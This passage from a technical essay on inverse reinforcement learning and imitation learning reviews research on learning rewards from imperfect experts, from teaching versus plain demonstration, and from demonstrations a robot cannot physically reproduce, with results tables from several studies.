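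The rewards that satisfy the condition for every expert form the *feasible set*, which can only shrink as experts are added. The method can search this set with linear programming, and it picks the reward that most favours the experts over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set can exclude every seriously wrong reward even when no expert is close to optimal. This requires the experts' combined behaviour to cover enough of the task and the stated bounds to be tight enough to expose the wrong rewards. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each expert knew how to use only one portal and walked past the others. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the number of experts rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method but barely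 changed with maximum-entropy IRL, from 0.564 to 0.550. Nineteen of the 20 experts ignore any given portal, so a method that rewards frequent behaviour learns to ignore portals.

In a language-model test with a similar design, each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly but made faulty calls to the other four. The learned score ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from chance.

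These results are good evidence that a learner can combine the skills of imperfect experts, but the method needs recorded actions and correct bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the bounds when they are unknown. The experts must also make different errors. If every expert taps its blocks, rewards for tapping remain in the feasible set, and the final selection step will tend to favour them because tapping distinguishes the experts from the baseline.

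### Films made to teach

An expert can also depart from the most efficient behaviour on purpose, to teach whoever is watching. A cook, for example, might wash their hands conspicuously after touching raw chicken. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) measured such departures in two experiments with 60 participants each. Some participants simply did a task, while the rest showed a partner how to do it and earned a bonus that depended on how well the partner then performed.

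In the first experiment, participants walked across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some routes revealed the goal earlier than others. In the second, they crossed coloured tiles to reach a goal, and any of three colours could be dangerous. Participants knew which colours were safe, but the partner did not.

| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Informative routes, out of 3 | 1.05 | 1.82 |
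| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

An existing IRL algorithm learned the tiles' values better from people demonstrating the task than from people simply doing it. It could explain their behaviour only by the colours of the tiles, so when someone looped across purple tiles, it inferred that purple was safe. An expert model of whole observation sequences isn't limited to tile colours and assigns a high probability to the looping itself. An imitator that matched the demonstrators would therefore retrace its steps about 14 times as often as one that matched the people simply doing the task. The extra steps carried no penalty on this grid, and the two groups earned similar totals, but in a kitchen such steps would take time.

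Films of people simply doing the task have the opposite fault, and they can break the third premise even when the camera records everything. Someone who takes the shortest route may never step on a purple tile. An expert model then gives purple tiles a low probability whether they are dangerous or merely out of the way. So films can omit relevant facts as well as include irrelevant ones, such as the colour of a wall.

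### Assuming the wrong kind of expert

A learner that assumes the expert is teaching can draw stronger conclusions, but the assumption may be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Suppose it is allowed half the time. When it is allowed, someone who is just walking somewhere picks the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a teacher always picks the grass to show that it is allowed. When it is forbidden, both use the pavement.

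The person takes the pavement. A robot that assumes it is watching a doer gives a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed, while one that assumes a teacher gives it zero. The table scores each combination by the average logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the truth:

| Person | Robot assumes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | teacher | 0 |
| Teacher | doer | −0.20 |
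| Doer | doer | −0.48 |
| Doer | teacher | −∞ |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations always rank in the same order, apart from ties, when the person and the robot share a payoff. The robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, so the correct assumption scores at least as well as the wrong one in the top two rows and in the bottom two. A robot that assumes a doer does at least as well when the person teaches, which puts the second row above the third. Mistaking a doer for a teacher is therefore the worse error.

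They then tested both assumptions on data from the coloured-tile experiment. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were just doing the task inferred the tiles' values at least as accurately as the robot that assumed they were teaching, though the difference was not significant. The model of teaching fit better than the model of doing for only 70% of the people trying to teach. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%. That was not enough to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

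Milli and Dragan also prove that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still be worse for inferring their goals. The extra accuracy may come from details unrelated to the goal. For the same reason, a sequence model that fits the expert's videos better may not describe the task better.

### Movements the imitator cannot make

If the imitator's body cannot produce the expert's movements, no policy matches the films, and the imitator has to choose which differences to accept. Sequence matching weighs these differences by their probability, not by their importance to the task. Suppose the expert carries a block through a film of 100 frames, faster than the imitator can move without losing its grip. If the imitator slows down and places the block, its arm may be two standard deviations from the expected position in every frame. A Gaussian model penalises this by 2 per frame, or 200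 in total. If the imitator keeps pace and drops the block five frames from the end, only those five frames differ from the expert's. Even with a penalty of 15 for each, the total is 75, so the likelihood reward is higher for dropping the block.

A self-model does not fix this, because it measures how varied the imitator's behaviour is, not which frames matter. VIPER's test on an unseen combination of arm and task does not address the problem either, because the arm itself had appeared in the training data.

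*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026) addresses the problem by changing the demonstrations. People perform a task with a hand-held gripper, without the robot. The method learns two models from the robot's own practice. An inverse dynamics model fills in the missing commands, and a forward model predicts where each command would take the robot. The closer the prediction is to the demonstrated position, the more feasible the movement.

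During recording, the method uses this measure of feasibility to make the handle vibrate when a movement is far beyond the robot's abilities. Afterwards, a screen shows the path coloured by feasibility. During training, the method discards infeasible steps and any episode that contains a long run of them. It trains the robot by cloning the estimated commands, so it doesn't need a reward.

Fifteen people recorded two tasks, first without feedback and then with one form of it. The baseline policies were trained on the recordings made without feedback, and nothing was discarded. These are the robot's success rates:

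| Feedback to the demonstrator | Inserting a peg | Tracing a circle |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0% | 26.7% |
| Screen | 78% | 60% |
| Vibration | 66% | 80% |
| Both | 90% | 88% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come from better demonstrations. With all the recordings made under both kinds of feedback, discarding infeasible steps raised success only from 88% to 90% on the peg and left it at 88% on the circle. With only the first half of those recordings, made while people were still adjusting, discarding such steps raised success from 32% to 76% on the peg and from 36% to 64% on the circle. Everyone recorded without feedback first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Only five people tried each form of feedback.

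One could apply the same filtering to videos before fitting an expert model, but if a crucial movement is too fast for the robot in every video, discarding the infeasible steps would remove that movement from the data. Takahashi and colleagues also note that the feedback shows people which part of a motion is infeasible but not how to correct it, and that it does not cover opening and closing the gripper.

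Alternatively, the imitator can plan its own movements with a reward learned from the expert. But here again, rewards that explain the same state sequences can favour different behaviour on a new body. Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways to proceed. Many methods choose arbitrarily among the rewards that fit. Another option is to minimise the loss under the worst reward that fits, but this is hard to compute and can make the imitator too cautious. Their own method is a compromise that averages the rewards that fit, and it can also handle a new constraint, such as a limit on energy use.

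### When copying is enough

Many engineers only want a robot that works as well as the expert and don't need to know what the expert wanted. Skalse and Abate accept this reply in both papers, and direct their warnings mainly at people who use IRL to discover an agent's real preferences.

As with Abbeel and Ng's feature totals, an imitator that matches the expert's observation sequences earns the same average return under every reward that depends only on those observations, so there is no need to identify the right one. A close match is again enough to earn nearly the same return. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 over whole episodes means that the probability of any event differs by at most 0.1, so the average return differs by at most a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest possible episode returns. An imitator that copies the tapping expert stacks as many blocks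 as the expert does, though it also wastes time on taps.

This guarantee requires that the expert performs well enough, that the films show people doing the task rather than teaching it, and that the imitator's body can reproduce what they do. It doesn't cover anything that matters but isn't visible on film, such as how hard a gripper squeezes. It also applies only when the imitator matches the expert, which the likelihood-ratio reward aims to achieve. An imitator trained on the likelihood reward alone may stack better than the expert or may stand still.
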